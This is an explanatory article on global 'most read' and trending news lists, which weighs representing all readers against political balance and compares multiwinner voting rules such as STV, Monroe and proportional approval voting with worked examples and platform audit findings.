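# Representing readers and keeping political balance in a news list shown to everyone

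## One news list for everyone, and two demands on it

A platform-wide list shows the same news items to every user of a website or app. Examples include the "most read" box on a newspaper's homepage, as well as the "trending" panel of a social network or the "top stories" section of a news app if the company does not adapt them to each user. Computer scientists call such lists non-personalised or global. They call the k items on display a top-k list, where k is usually a small number such as five or ten.

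People make two demands of a shared news list that they seldom make of a private feed. They want it to represent the preferences of all its users, including minorities and people who rarely click, and to be politically balanced. Mondal, Bal and colleagues (2020) considered both demands together in *Two-Sided Fairness in Non-Personalised Recommendations*, and observed that researchers had traditionally studied them separately.

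### Where such lists appear

Newspapers' most-read lists are not all based on the same kind of data, even though they look alike. Zamith (2017), in *A Computational Approach for Examining the Comparability of "Most-Viewed Lists"*, followed the lists of 21 news organisations for two months. He recorded how quickly each list changed during the day and how long a story took to reach it. The organisations fell into clusters on these measures, which indicates that they were reporting different data. Lists that change quickly and pick up new stories quickly probably reflect the past hour, while slower lists probably reflect the past day. News organisations rarely state which period they use. Some also let readers choose between measures. Readers of The New York Times, for example, could switch between the most-viewed and most-emailed stories.

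"Trending" usually refers to a rise in attention rather than a high level of it. Google's *Explore the searches that are Trending now* covers searches that have recently surged and that relate to a news story. X, formerly Twitter, selects topics that are popular now and leaves out those that are popular every day. By default, X tailors its trends to the accounts a user follows and to the user's interests and location. Twitter was already tailoring trends by default in 2016. A user who selects a place instead sees the topics popular there, untailored. In the European Union, the "What's happening" box beside the home timeline is also untailored, according to X's *Trends Recommendations*. Mondal and colleagues' example of a global list, Twitter's trending topics, therefore holds only for the untailored version.

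*Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) examined two lists in Apple News, when the app had more than 85 million monthly users. Apple's editors chose five Top Stories from the 100 to 200 pitches they received each day, and an algorithm chose six Trending Stories, or four on small screens. To test whether Trending Stories was personalised, Bandy and Diakopoulos paid people to take screenshots at the same moment and compared the headlines with those on a simulated phone that had no user history. Of 83 usable screenshots, 74 showed only headlines that were also on the simulated phone. The other nine each had one extra headline, left over from the version of the list just before the latest update. Moving a simulated phone through the 50 state capitals made no difference either. The list was still not identical for everyone, because users who blocked a publisher stopped seeing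 its stories.

European law gives the largest platforms a further reason to build lists that do not depend on the individual. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, obliges them to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. The digital-rights organisation EDRi (2026) explains profiling here as the collection and automated analysis of personal data such as online behaviour. TikTok (2023) responded with a switch that fills the main feed with videos popular locally and worldwide. However, an option without profiling need not show everyone the same list. With the same switch on, TikTok's "Following" feed shows each user videos from the creators they follow, in chronological order.

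### One reader's gain takes a slot from another

A personalised feed can show a cycling fan more stories about cycling and a pensioner more about pensions, and neither loses anything. A platform-wide list cannot, because everyone sees the same k stories. If k is 10 and the list is full, adding a cycling story means removing another story for everyone. The pensioner then sees a cycling story and perhaps one fewer about pensions.

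A shared news list has a limited number of slots, but one slot can satisfy many readers. A report on a coming storm may please nearly every reader, while a match report that takes up the same space may please a few thousand. Much of the difficulty in building a shared list comes from readers whose interests overlap little, because each slot that serves one group is one the other group would have filled differently.

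### Articles, readers and approvals

In research on these lists, a platform picks k articles from a pool of candidates and shows them to all n users. Each user may have a score for each candidate, a number showing how much the user likes the article. Few readers rate the news, so researchers usually derive scores from behaviour. In *Equality of Voice* (2019), Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues used reading times from the Norwegian news site Adresseavisen. They divided the time a reader spent on a story by the average for all its readers, so that long articles would gain no advantage. Then they sorted each reader's results into fifths and converted these to ratings from 1 to 5. For stories a reader had never opened, they predicted a rating from the patterns in everybody's reading.

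An approval is a yes-or-no record that a user likes an item, so it is simpler than a score. The user may state it, for example with a "like" button, or the platform may infer it, for example by counting every score above some threshold as a yes. Inferred approvals can be wrong, since people sometimes read an article to the end because it annoys them.

Total approval is the number of approvals that the chosen items receive, summed over all users, and it is the usual measure of collective satisfaction. If A(u) is the set of articles that user u approves and W is the list, then

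total approval of W = Σ |A(u) ∩ W|, summed over all n users.

For example, three readers share a list with room for two articles. Anna approves articles 1 and 2, Ben approves only article 2, and Carla approves only article 3. A list of articles 1 and 2 gets two approvals from Anna, one from Ben and none from Carla, for a total of three. A list of articles 2 and 3 gets one approval from each reader, also a total of three. The measure scores the two lists equally, even though the first contains nothing Carla approves.

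Adding up how many users approve each article on the list gives the same total. The list with the highest total approval therefore consists of the k articles with the most approvals, which is roughly what a "most liked" box contains.

Politics adds two more labels, one on articles and one on readers. An article's political leaning can be judged by its text or its publisher. Mondal and colleagues used the text, labelling an article left or right according to which side's typical words appeared more often in it. The Media Research Center, a conservative American media watchdog, used the publisher when it examined Apple News in January 2026. Fox News reported that of 620 stories, 440 came from outlets rated left-leaning, 180 from those rated centrist and none from those rated right-leaning. This method counts an Associated Press report on a snowstorm as left-leaning because the Center puts the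 agency on the left.

A reader's political leaning is a fact about a person. A platform can learn it by asking, or can guess it from what the person reads and follows. Studies of personalised feeds often need it alongside the first label. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of timelines on Twitter/X, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024)

 measured how closely the news in a timeline matched the politics of the person reading it, and nobody can compute such a match from the articles alone.

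A list can be balanced by the labels of its articles but one-sided by the labels of the readers it pleases. Suppose five articles are labelled left and five right, but the five on the right are all columns by conservatives attacking their own party. Left-leaning readers may enjoy all ten, and right-leaning readers none. Mondal and colleagues had no labels for individual readers. They described the audience by the ratio of time it spent on left-labelled articles to time it spent on right-labelled ones. That ratio can be the same whether everyone reads a mixture or some people read only left-labelled articles and the rest only right-labelled ones.

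### The two demands

Mondal and colleagues call the first demand user fairness, meaning that a list shown to everyone should fairly represent the interests of everyone on the platform. They took the idea from Chakraborty and colleagues, who worried that small, very active groups decide what trends while most users express no preference. Their remedy starts from "equality of voice", the principle that each user counts the same however much they click. To apply it to silent users, a platform has to estimate what they would have chosen, so the list's fairness depends on the quality of the estimates. Chakraborty and colleagues added that groups of users with shared tastes should get a share of the list in proportion to their size, and that an item a majority dislikes should stay off it.

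The second demand is organisational fairness, which Mondal and colleagues define as political or ideological balance in the recommended set and treat as a requirement from the platform's side. The term comes from *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice* (2020), in which Burke, Voida and colleagues discuss fairness that arises from an organisation's own mission rather than from the law. They were not writing about political news. Their main example is Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to entrepreneurs, mostly in developing countries, and whose mission includes equitable access to capital. They point out that even within Kiva, fairness can mean rewarding the best business plans, funding the clients of each partner organisation at equal rates, or favouring regions that lenders neglect. They proposed treating such concerns as voters, each with its own ranking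 of the possible outcomes.

It was Mondal and colleagues who applied this to political balance. They use a single measure of balance, whereas Burke and colleagues expected several rival ideas of fairness within one organisation. A news company may also have no mission to provide balance, or may be interested in it mainly because outsiders insist.

Apple recently came under this kind of pressure from outside. In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in response to the Media Research Center's count (Fortune, *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'*, 2026). According to the FTC, favouring or suppressing articles for their politics may break the law if it contradicts the company's terms of service, if it departs from what consumers reasonably expect and the company fails to disclose it, or if it causes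 them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The letter does not assert a general duty of balance, and on the first two grounds, what a company owes its readers depends heavily on what it has led them to expect.

The count is disputed. Android Authority objected that the Center had looked only at top-20 lists, and only at certain times in the morning, and that Fox News regularly appears on such lists at other hours. In December 2026 the Center's president again urged the FTC to investigate, as Cornelio (2026) reported on the Center's own site in *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) replied that the Center's research methods created the problem it complained of. Whichever side is right about the sampling, the count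 concerns outlets, not what Apple News users wanted to read, so it bears on organisational fairness but not user fairness.

### The list as an elected committee

Choosing a top-k list resembles electing a committee, and the comparison makes both demands easier to state. Chakraborty and colleagues treat each interval, which may last five minutes or a day, as an election. The articles in circulation are the candidates, users vote by reading, sharing or posting them, and the k articles that reach the list are the winners. Mondal and colleagues make the same comparison, with scores as the votes. Electing 10 articles is closer to filling a council than to choosing a president. The number of seats is fixed, everyone lives with the same result, and voters may care about the make-up of the whole council as well as about each member. User fairness concerns how well the council represents its voters,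 and organisational fairness concerns the mix of political labels among its members. The comparison is loose in places, since readers do not know that they are voting and most of them cast no ballot on a given day. But an ordinary most-viewed box already works as a kind of election. Chakraborty and colleagues identify it as weighted voting, in which each person may vote for any number of candidates, any number of times, and the highest counts win.

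## How adding up preferences tilts the list

Suppose 100 readers share a list with room for ten articles. Sixty of them approve of only the same ten left-leaning articles, and the other 40 approve of only the same ten right-leaning articles. A platform that picks the ten most-approved articles will pick the left-leaning ones, because each has 60 approvals and each right-leaning article has 40. The list gets 10 × 60 = 600 approvals in total, and 40 readers approve of nothing on it.

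Every other mix scores lower:

| Left/right articles on the list | Total approval | Liked by each left-leaning reader | Liked by each right-leaning reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 600 | 10 | 0 |
| 6/4 | 520 | 6 | 4 |
| 5/5 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| 0/10 | 400 | 0 | 10 |

The 6/4 list matches the split among readers and has something for everyone, but it scores 80 points lower than the list that has nothing for 40 of them. This can happen without anyone favouring the left or cheating.

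### Why 60% of readers can fill every slot

If L is the number of left-leaning articles on the list, then

total approval = 60L + 40(10 − L) = 400 + 20L.

Replacing a right-leaning article with a left-leaning one therefore always adds 20, and the total keeps rising until no right-leaning article is left. The tenth left-leaning article adds as much as the first, although the 60 readers already have nine others to choose from and may have time for only three. The first right-leaning article adds nothing extra for reaching 40 people who would otherwise have nothing to choose from.

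The list tilts because each article is scored on its own. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the general form in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, a paper on which comments a platform should highlight. Each item gets a score, and a list's score is the sum of its items' scores, as with total approval. Changing how items are scored does not remove the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a platform picks three comments to show six users, and scores each comment by how well it does with both of two groups. The same two users like all three top-scoring comments. The other four users get no comment they like, even though they form two pairs that each agree on a comment.

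The size of the majority makes little difference. With 51 left-leaning readers and 49 right-leaning ones, the best list is again ten left-leaning articles, with a total of 510 against 500 for an even split. If two of the 51 changed sides, the best list would be ten right-leaning articles. A small shift in votes can similarly flip every seat on a city council elected at large, where each voter casts as many votes as there are seats.

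Voting theorists know this weakness well. *Dynamic Proportional Rankings* (2021) describes ranking by number of approvals as not proportional and uses it mainly as a benchmark for other methods. In *Proportional Rankings* (2016), Skowron, Lackner and colleagues explain that a proportional ranking would give each group of like-minded voters its share of the top two places, the top five, the top ten and so on. In the running example, the top five would hold three left-leaning articles and two right-leaning ones. Ranking by approvals puts all ten left-leaning articles first, so a longer list does nothing for the 40 until it reaches the eleventh place.

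### Splitting support, and uniting it

The example assumes that readers approve everything they like. In practice they click on a few articles and never see most of the others. Suppose that each reader clicks once, and that each side spreads its clicks evenly over the articles that appeal to it. Then

clicks per article = readers on that side × clicks per reader ÷ articles that appeal to them.

Ten left-leaning articles get six clicks each and ten right-leaning articles get four, so left-leaning articles again fill the whole list. If publishers had put out only four right-leaning articles that day, each would have gotten ten clicks, all four would have made the list, and the split would have been 6/4. The 40 right-leaning readers would have gone from no slots to four because their clicks fell on fewer articles, even though their politics and level of activity were the same.

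A majority can also lose this way if its clicks are split among too many articles. Suppose there are 20 left-leaning articles, many of them about the same event, and each gets three clicks. If ten right-leaning articles get four clicks each, they fill the list, even though the left-leaning articles got more clicks in total.

Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which vote splitting lets an item win even though most voters dislike it. One hundred voters choose two winners from five items, and only first choices count. Two similar items on one subject get 30 and 9 votes, and two similar items on another get 20 and 19, so each subject has 39 supporters. The fifth item, with an extreme view, gets 22 votes and takes the second place, although the other 78 voters all rank it last.

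Splitting happens because each reader's clicks are limited. If readers could approve every article they liked, ten versions of one story would not compete for support. Instead, if 60 readers liked the story, each version would get 60 approvals and the same event would fill all ten slots.

A small group gains most when its members all click the same item. In the earlier case, each left-leaning article got six clicks and each right-leaning one got four. If seven of the 40 right-leaning readers all click the same article, it goes to the top. Seven per cent of the readers then have a slot, and the other 33 right-leaning readers have none unless they like that article. In Twitter data from July 2017, Chakraborty and colleagues found that hashtags such as #fakeNewsCNN and #IdiotTrump won under simple counts, although they estimated that more than 90% of users disliked them. They inferred this dislike,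 since few of those users had ever expressed a view on the hashtags. But the two hashtags come from opposite camps, which suggests that a determined group on either side can do this.

### Whose clicks count

The formula also shows that the smaller side can take all ten slots if its readers are more active. With 60 left-leaning readers and 40 right-leaning ones, the right-leaning readers need only a little more than one and a half times as many clicks each. If each of them clicks on two articles while each left-leaning reader clicks on one, right-leaning articles get eight clicks each and left-leaning ones get six.

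Counting each reader at most once per article stops people from pushing up a favourite by reopening it, but someone who reads ten articles still has ten times the influence of someone who reads one. A group also loses influence when its members do not visit. If 25 of the 60 left-leaning readers stay away that day, the remaining 35 produce only 3.5 clicks per article, and the articles preferred by the other 40 readers fill the whole list.

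Chakraborty and colleagues measured how few people influence Twitter's trending topics. Their data covered about 15 million users in the United States, and they divided July 2017 into 15-minute rounds. On average, 0.052% of the users, or roughly 7,800 people, influenced the choice of topics in a round. Their support was split among at least 3,000 hashtags on average, so most trends had the backing of less than 0.001% of users, which is fewer than 150 people. Only 35% of those who took part used a single hashtag once. The others used several or repeated one, though it is unclear whether Twitter counted the repeats.

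These percentages are probably too low. The data came from a 1% sample of tweets, so someone who posted one hashtag in a round had about a 1% chance of being counted as a participant in that round. The 15 million, by contrast, includes everyone who appeared in the sample at least once in six months. The data also leave out people who read Twitter without posting, and counting them would lower the percentages. The basic finding, that a small fraction of users decides each round, would hold even after a large correction.

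In the same researchers' data from Adresseavisen, known online as Adressa, 4.54% of the 3.1 million readers read any news on an average day. Around 2,000 stories were candidates for the ten places on a most-read list. Many of the other 95% of readers may have been occasional visitors with no particular wish to influence the list. But the day's clicks do not show what any of them would have picked, so their choices must be estimated.

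Comments are even more concentrated. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, from 2008 to 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote about half of all comments, averaging roughly nine times as many per person as the rest. The inequality was greatest in political news, greater on the most widely read stories, and rose sharply during presidential elections. A "most commented" list would therefore be least representative where people care most about balance.

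When the busiest users have the most say over a list, their influence tilts it politically only if their politics differ from other users'. *Who Makes Trends?* (Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues, 2017) showed that the people behind many Twitter trends differ demographically from Twitter's users in general. Evidence on politics comes from *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context*, a 2026 study of the Twitter debate about Catalonia. When the researchers kept only the more active users, the pro-independence share grew, reaching 67% in the most active group, and the range of opinion narrowed.

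Reddit's large American politics forum, r/politics, has an audience much like the one in the running example. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, found that 58.6% of the active members they surveyed were liberal, while 74.4% of the links posted there went to liberal-leaning outlets. The gap of about 16 points is rough, because it compares 218 people from a paid survey panel with 50,000 posts, of which only 59.1% linked to outlets with a political rating, and conservatives can also post articles from liberal newspapers. The researchers also found a plausible cause. In a survey across twelve political forums on Reddit, people who thought they held a minority opinion kept it to themselves 72.1% of the time and were less likely to upvote posts that expressed it. If a platform counts upvotes as approvals, it will undercount minorities on the subjects that divide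 its users most, and the resulting list may make them feel even more outnumbered.

### Which actions count

A platform also has to decide what to add up. The mix of people who click differs from the mix who like, share, save or comment, so switching from one measure to another can change a list's political lean. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) found that videos it classed as oppositional received more likes, shares and saves per view, both on Donald Trump and on Israel and Palestine. For the Trump videos, the effect size was 0.69 for saves but only 0.07 for comments. A "most saved" list of Trump videos would therefore probably lean clearly towards oppositional ones, and a "most commented" list hardly at all. The audit found no matching difference in how many people the videos reached.

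*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) compared each political leaning's share of engagement with its share of the content in circulation. These usually differed, but the leaning that gained varied by platform and period. On Truth Social the two shares nearly matched, probably because little besides right-leaning content circulates there.

The most direct evidence on a shared news list comes from an experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025). Americans saw ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions ranging from far left to far right. They clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it. In the first round, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Participants with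 strongly left-wing views said they would like or share what they read about 50% of the time, and those with strongly right-wing views about 47%. The rate among moderates and centrists was between 30% and 40%.

The researchers calculated an article's popularity by adding up points from readers. A click added one point, and a click followed by a like or share added 1 + η points, where η (eta) is the reward for engagement. With η at 0, every click counts equally. With η at 100, someone who likes half of what they read adds an average of 51 points per click, and someone who likes 35% of it adds 36. The first reader, who is more extreme, therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence per click as the second.

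An article's position in the list then magnifies the difference. Each place an article moved up made it about 1.09 times as likely to be clicked, which compounds to 2.2 times from tenth place to first. When a few enthusiastic readers move an article up the list, it becomes more visible to everyone else, and some of them click on it because of its higher position.

In simulations based on this behaviour, raising η shifted reading towards the extremes even when everyone saw the same list. The researchers did not test that case on people. Their second experiment, with 1,534 participants, compared a shared list that counted only clicks with separate lists for left, centre and right that also rewarded likes and shares. Clicks on extreme articles from a reader's own side were about 20% higher in the second condition, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewarding likes and shares from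 that of splitting the audience. In the simulations, splitting the audience had the stronger effect.

### Is it the audience or the counting?

A list may lean left because its readers do. If the country in the running example is evenly divided, the site's audience is ten points further left than the public, and a list of six left-leaning and four right-leaning articles would reflect that audience accurately. Adding up preferences causes the further shift from six left-leaning articles to ten. Separating the two effects requires a record of what readers want that does not depend on how often they click, such as a survey or an estimate for each user.

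Without such a record, a lopsided count is hard to interpret. Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, collected more than 50 polls on X about support for German parties. The far-right AfD averaged 44% in these polls and the Christian Democrats 12%, while traditional polls had the Christian Democrats about eight points ahead of the AfD. X users may have differed from German voters, AfD supporters may have been more eager to vote in online polls, and bots may have voted too. The totals alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

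*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares the first 100 posts that participants in the United States would have seen in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. Comparing both feeds for the same person keeps the audience constant. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts 3.1% more likely, while posts from news organisations were 58.1% less likely. These are personal feeds, so the results give little direct evidence about a platform-wide list. But the conservative share of political posts rose for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, which would not happen if the feed merely matched each reader's politics. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization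 Algorithms at Scale* (2026) similarly reports that X's algorithmic feed increased right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users and reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning ones.

Part of this lean may come from ranking by engagement. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, examined the feeds of 806 Americans from February 2023 and found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feed. The gain disappeared once they controlled for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or reposted them. This is consistent with a ranking that promotes a provocative style, which right-leaning accounts happened to use more. However, the finding is only a correlation, and Musk's attention to an account doesn't reflect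 readers' preferences.

The German study suggests that engagement alone doesn't explain which politicians' posts the feed showed. Prama and colleagues set up two accounts that followed similar numbers of politicians from every major party. In January 2025, AfD politicians wrote 15.2% of the politicians' posts but 37.9% of those shown in the algorithmic feed. The Social Democrats wrote 12.5% of the posts but 1% of those shown. AfD posts attracted more likes and reposts, and the number of likes was the strongest predictor of whether a post appeared. But after the researchers allowed for engagement, posts from the AfD and the left-wing populist BSW still appeared more often than expected. Their model explained only 7% of the variation, so the party effect could reflect many things they couldn't measure, including the content of the posts.

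*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) calculated what automated test accounts would have seen if a video's chance of appearing had depended only on its engagement. The calculation had 48 versions, with different measures of engagement and different weights for recent videos. For most of the measures, adding up engagement would have tilted the feed toward Democratic content. The accounts actually received more Republican content, and by a wider margin than any of the 48 versions predicted. If the researchers had looked only at the feed, they might have attributed the Republican lean to the enthusiasm of Republican users.

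### When adding up does not tilt the list

Adding up approvals does no harm when readers largely agree. If all 100 readers approve the same ten articles, those ten make the list and everybody likes everything on it. Partial agreement helps too. Suppose six articles, on topics such as a storm or a rail strike, appeal to all 100 readers, while the rest of the pool divides them 60 to 40 as before. The platform picks the six shared articles and four left-leaning ones, for a total of 840 approvals. Right-leaning readers still lose all four contested slots, but they like six of the ten articles. Giving them two of the contested slots would lower the total by only 40.

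Counting clicks on political news can also favour the middle. When D'Ignazi and colleagues gave everyone the same list and ignored likes and shares, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of ten, even though the subjects were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Articles from the left ranked above those from the right, perhaps because participants leaned slightly left on these subjects. But the experiment included only two articles from each political position, so no side could fill the list as the 60 readers do.

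A list can have no political tilt and still leave some readers out. If 60 readers want football and 40 want theatre, and their preferences are unrelated to their politics, the ten most-approved articles will all be about football. An audit of political labels would not detect that the list has nothing for the 40 readers who want theatre.

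## Voting rules meant to represent every reader

Counting approvals leaves 40 of the 100 readers in the running example with no article they approved, because it scores each article on its own. Voting theorists have studied the same problem in parliaments and councils, and some of their rules consider which voters already have a representative when filling the next seat. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one of these rules, the single transferable vote, for trending topics and most-read lists. Mondal and colleagues later tried it and five other rules on Norwegian news readers.

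In their standard form, all six rules use rankings instead of approvals, so each reader orders the candidate articles from best to worst. In the running example, suppose there are 20 candidates. The 60 left-leaning readers rank all ten left-leaning articles above all ten right-leaning ones, and the other 40 readers do the reverse. Tastes vary within each side, so that each of its ten articles gets the same number of first places from that side's readers, the same number of second places, and so on.

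### What each rule rewards

*Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) defines all six. The simplest is the single non-transferable vote (SNTV), which counts only first choices and selects the k articles with the most. It favors articles with devoted fans, and an article that everybody ranks second scores zero. In the example, it gives the same result as counting one click per reader. Left-leaning articles fill the list because each has six first choices, against four for each of the others.

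Under bloc voting, each reader names k favourites, and the k articles named most often win. This is close to ranking by total approval and gives the same result here, with each left-leaning article named 60 times and each right-leaning one 40 times. If more than half of the readers name the same k articles, those articles fill the whole list, which *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (2026) describes as winner-takes-all.

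Under the k-Borda rule, each reader ranks all m candidates, giving m − 1 points to the first choice, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The k articles with the most points win, which favors articles that few readers rank low. In the example, readers give an average of 14.5 points to articles from their own side and 4.5 to the others. A left-leaning article gets 60 × 14.5 + 40 × 4.5 = 1,050 points and a right-leaning one gets 850, so all 10 articles on the list are again left-leaning.

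The single transferable vote (STV) also begins with first choices, but votes can move. An article wins a slot when it reaches a quota, usually the Droop quota:

quota = n ÷ (k + 1), rounded down, plus 1.

Each winning article uses up a quota of votes, and any surplus passes to its voters' next choices. When no article reaches the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and its votes pass on in the same way. This favours articles that a sizeable group can agree on, even if its members had different first choices. In the example the quota is 10, so the 60 left-leaning readers have enough votes for six articles and the 40 right-leaning readers have enough for four.

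Under the Chamberlin-Courant rule, each reader's representative is the article on the list that the reader ranks highest. The rule picks the list whose representatives get the most Borda points from their readers. A second article that a reader likes adds nothing, so the rule rewards variety but gives little weight to the size of each group. In the approval version, a list's score is the number of readers who like at least one article on it, so a 9/1 list and a 1/9 list both score 100.

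The Monroe rule also requires each article to represent the same number of readers, or as nearly as possible. With 100 readers and ten slots, each article represents ten readers. Only a list of six left-leaning and four right-leaning articles can then give every reader a representative they approve of, since a seventh left-leaning article would have to represent ten right-leaning readers.

| Rule | What it counts | Left/right split in the example |
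|---|---|---|
| SNTV | First choices | 10/0 |
| Bloc | Places in readers' top ten | 10/0 |
| k-Borda | Every position in every ranking | 10/0 |
| STV | Transferable votes, up to a quota | 6/4 |
| Chamberlin-Courant, with approvals | Readers who like at least one article | Anything from 9/1 to 1/9 |
| Monroe, with approvals | The same, with ten readers per article | 6/4 |

Bloc voting and k-Borda pick individually popular articles, while STV, Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe spread representation across readers. SNTV also picks individually popular articles, but it protects a minority that agrees on a favourite. With n readers and k slots, any article that at least n/k readers rank first gets a slot.

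A rule that spreads representation can drop an article when the list gets longer. Elkind and colleagues proved that a rule keeps all its winners as the list grows only if it ranks the candidates once and takes the top k. SNTV and k-Borda do this, and the other four rules do not. If Apple News had used STV, the six Trending Stories on larger screens might not have included all four shown on small ones. Dropping an article can be reasonable when an audience ranges from left to right. A centrist article is the natural choice for a single slot, but with two slots, a moderate article from each side may represent the audience better than the centrist one plus an article from one side.

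In *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019) compared the rules in simulated elections. They scattered 200 voters and 200 candidates on a plane whose axes stood for two issues, and each voter ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. Each election had 20 winners, and they ran 10,000 elections for each of four ways of scattering the points. The k-Borda winners clustered in the centre, while the winners under STV, Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe were spread out.

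The variance in the number of winners across the four quarters of the plane measures how lopsided a result is. With points spread evenly over a square, the variance was about 1 for STV, slightly under 0.8 for Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe, 3.3 for SNTV and 17.8 for bloc voting. SNTV looked proportional when thousands of elections were combined, but single elections were erratic, which is a drawback for a list that most readers see once. These results come from elections in which the candidates resembled the voters, and the articles available on a given day may not match readers' tastes nearly so well.

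### A worked example of STV

The earlier vote-splitting example from Chakraborty and colleagues also shows how transfers work. Items 1 and 2 are on one subject, items 3 and 4 are on another, and item 5 is the extreme one. Item 5 wins a place when only first choices count, although 78 of the 100 voters rank it last. Under STV with two winners, the quota is 34 votes (100 ÷ 3, rounded down, plus 1).

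| Step | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 30 | 9 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Item 2 drops out and its 9 votes go to item 1 | 39, wins | – | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Item 1's surplus of 5 goes to item 4 | – | – | 20 | 24 | 22 |
| Item 3 drops out and its 20 votes go to item 4 | – | – | – | 44, wins | 22 |

Each subject ends up with one item. Chakraborty and colleagues had to assume where some of the votes would go, but item 5 loses under any assumption. The other 78 voters rank it last, so it can't gain their votes, and those votes are enough to fill two quotas of 34.

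This protection depends on the length of the list. With the same votes and four slots, the quota falls to 21 and item 5 wins with its 22 first choices. On a list of ten, any item ranked first by slightly more than one-eleventh of users gets in, however much everyone else dislikes it. Proportional shares therefore conflict with Chakraborty and colleagues' other aim, keeping out items that a majority dislikes, whenever a group large enough to earn a slot wants an item that most other users dislike.

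### Three guarantees

A platform can also start from a property it wants the list to have, then look for a rule that produces such a list. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduces two such properties for approval votes. The weaker one, justified representation (JR), requires that if at least n/k readers all approve some article, at least one of those readers must approve something on the list.

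In the 60/40 example, n/k is 10. The 40 right-leaning readers share ten articles they approve, so a 10/0 list violates JR and a 9/1 list satisfies it. JR is stronger than the phrase "at least one of them" may suggest, because it applies to every group of ten readers who approve the same article. Even if the 40 had more varied tastes and agreed on just one article, a list that satisfies JR could leave at most nine of them without any article they approve, because ten such readers would violate the rule.

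Ranking by approvals can violate JR whenever a list has three or more slots. A simple alternative always satisfies JR. It picks the most-approved article, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the remaining readers. Suppose there are n readers and k slots, and a group of n/k readers all approve the same article, but none of them approves any article on the list. Their article was available at every step, so each chosen article must have had at least n/k approvals among the remaining readers. After k steps, the method would have set aside all n readers, including the group. This is a contradiction, because the method only sets aside readers who approve a chosen article.

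In the example, this method satisfies every reader after picking one article from each side, so the platform can fill the other eight slots as it likes. Revel and colleagues use this kind of freedom in their method for ranking comments, which picks the highest-scoring set that satisfies JR. But the method can also give tiny groups too much of the list. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three slots in which 98 voters approve both a and b, one approves only c, and one approves only d. The method picks a or b, then both c and d, so two voters get two-thirds of the list.

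Extended justified representation (EJR) takes more account of a group's size. For every whole number ℓ, if at least ℓ × n/k readers all approve the same ℓ articles, at least one of those readers must approve at least ℓ articles on the list. Everyone on a side approves the same articles, so only a list with six articles for the 60 readers and four for the 40 satisfies EJR.

Proportional approval voting is the only rule Aziz and colleagues examined that always satisfies EJR. It gives a list 1 point for the first article a reader likes, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. In the example, a sixth left-leaning article adds 60/6 = 10 points and a fourth right-leaning one adds 40/4 = 10. A seventh left-leaning article would add only 8.6 and a fifth right-leaning one only 8, so the highest-scoring list has six left-leaning articles and four right-leaning ones.

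Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) is a similar guarantee for rankings. Readers form a solid coalition for a set of articles if they all rank every article in the set above every article outside it, even if they order the set differently. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (Aziz and Lee, 2017) defines PSC as guaranteeing a coalition with at least ℓ quotas of readers at least ℓ articles from its set, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ. The quota can be n/k or as low as just over n/(k + 1). With either quota, the 60 readers get at least six articles and the 40 get at least four. Those minimums fill all ten places, so PSC forces a 6/4 list.

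PSC applies to a different kind of ballot from the other two, so it is not simply the strongest of the three. Aziz and Lee extended it to rankings with ties, which include approvals as a special case. On approvals, with a quota of n/k, the extended version is equivalent to a guarantee that is stronger than JR and weaker than EJR. Under this guarantee, a group that is owed four articles gets four that are each approved by at least one member, but no single member has to approve all four.

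Slight differences in what a group's members rank highest can also void the PSC guarantee, as *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A right-leaning reader who ranks a football report above some of the ten right-leaning articles no longer belongs to the solid coalition for those ten. Real audiences may contain few solid coalitions along political lines, in which case PSC would guarantee little political representation. JR and EJR handle mixed tastes better because a group's members need to share only some of the articles they approve.

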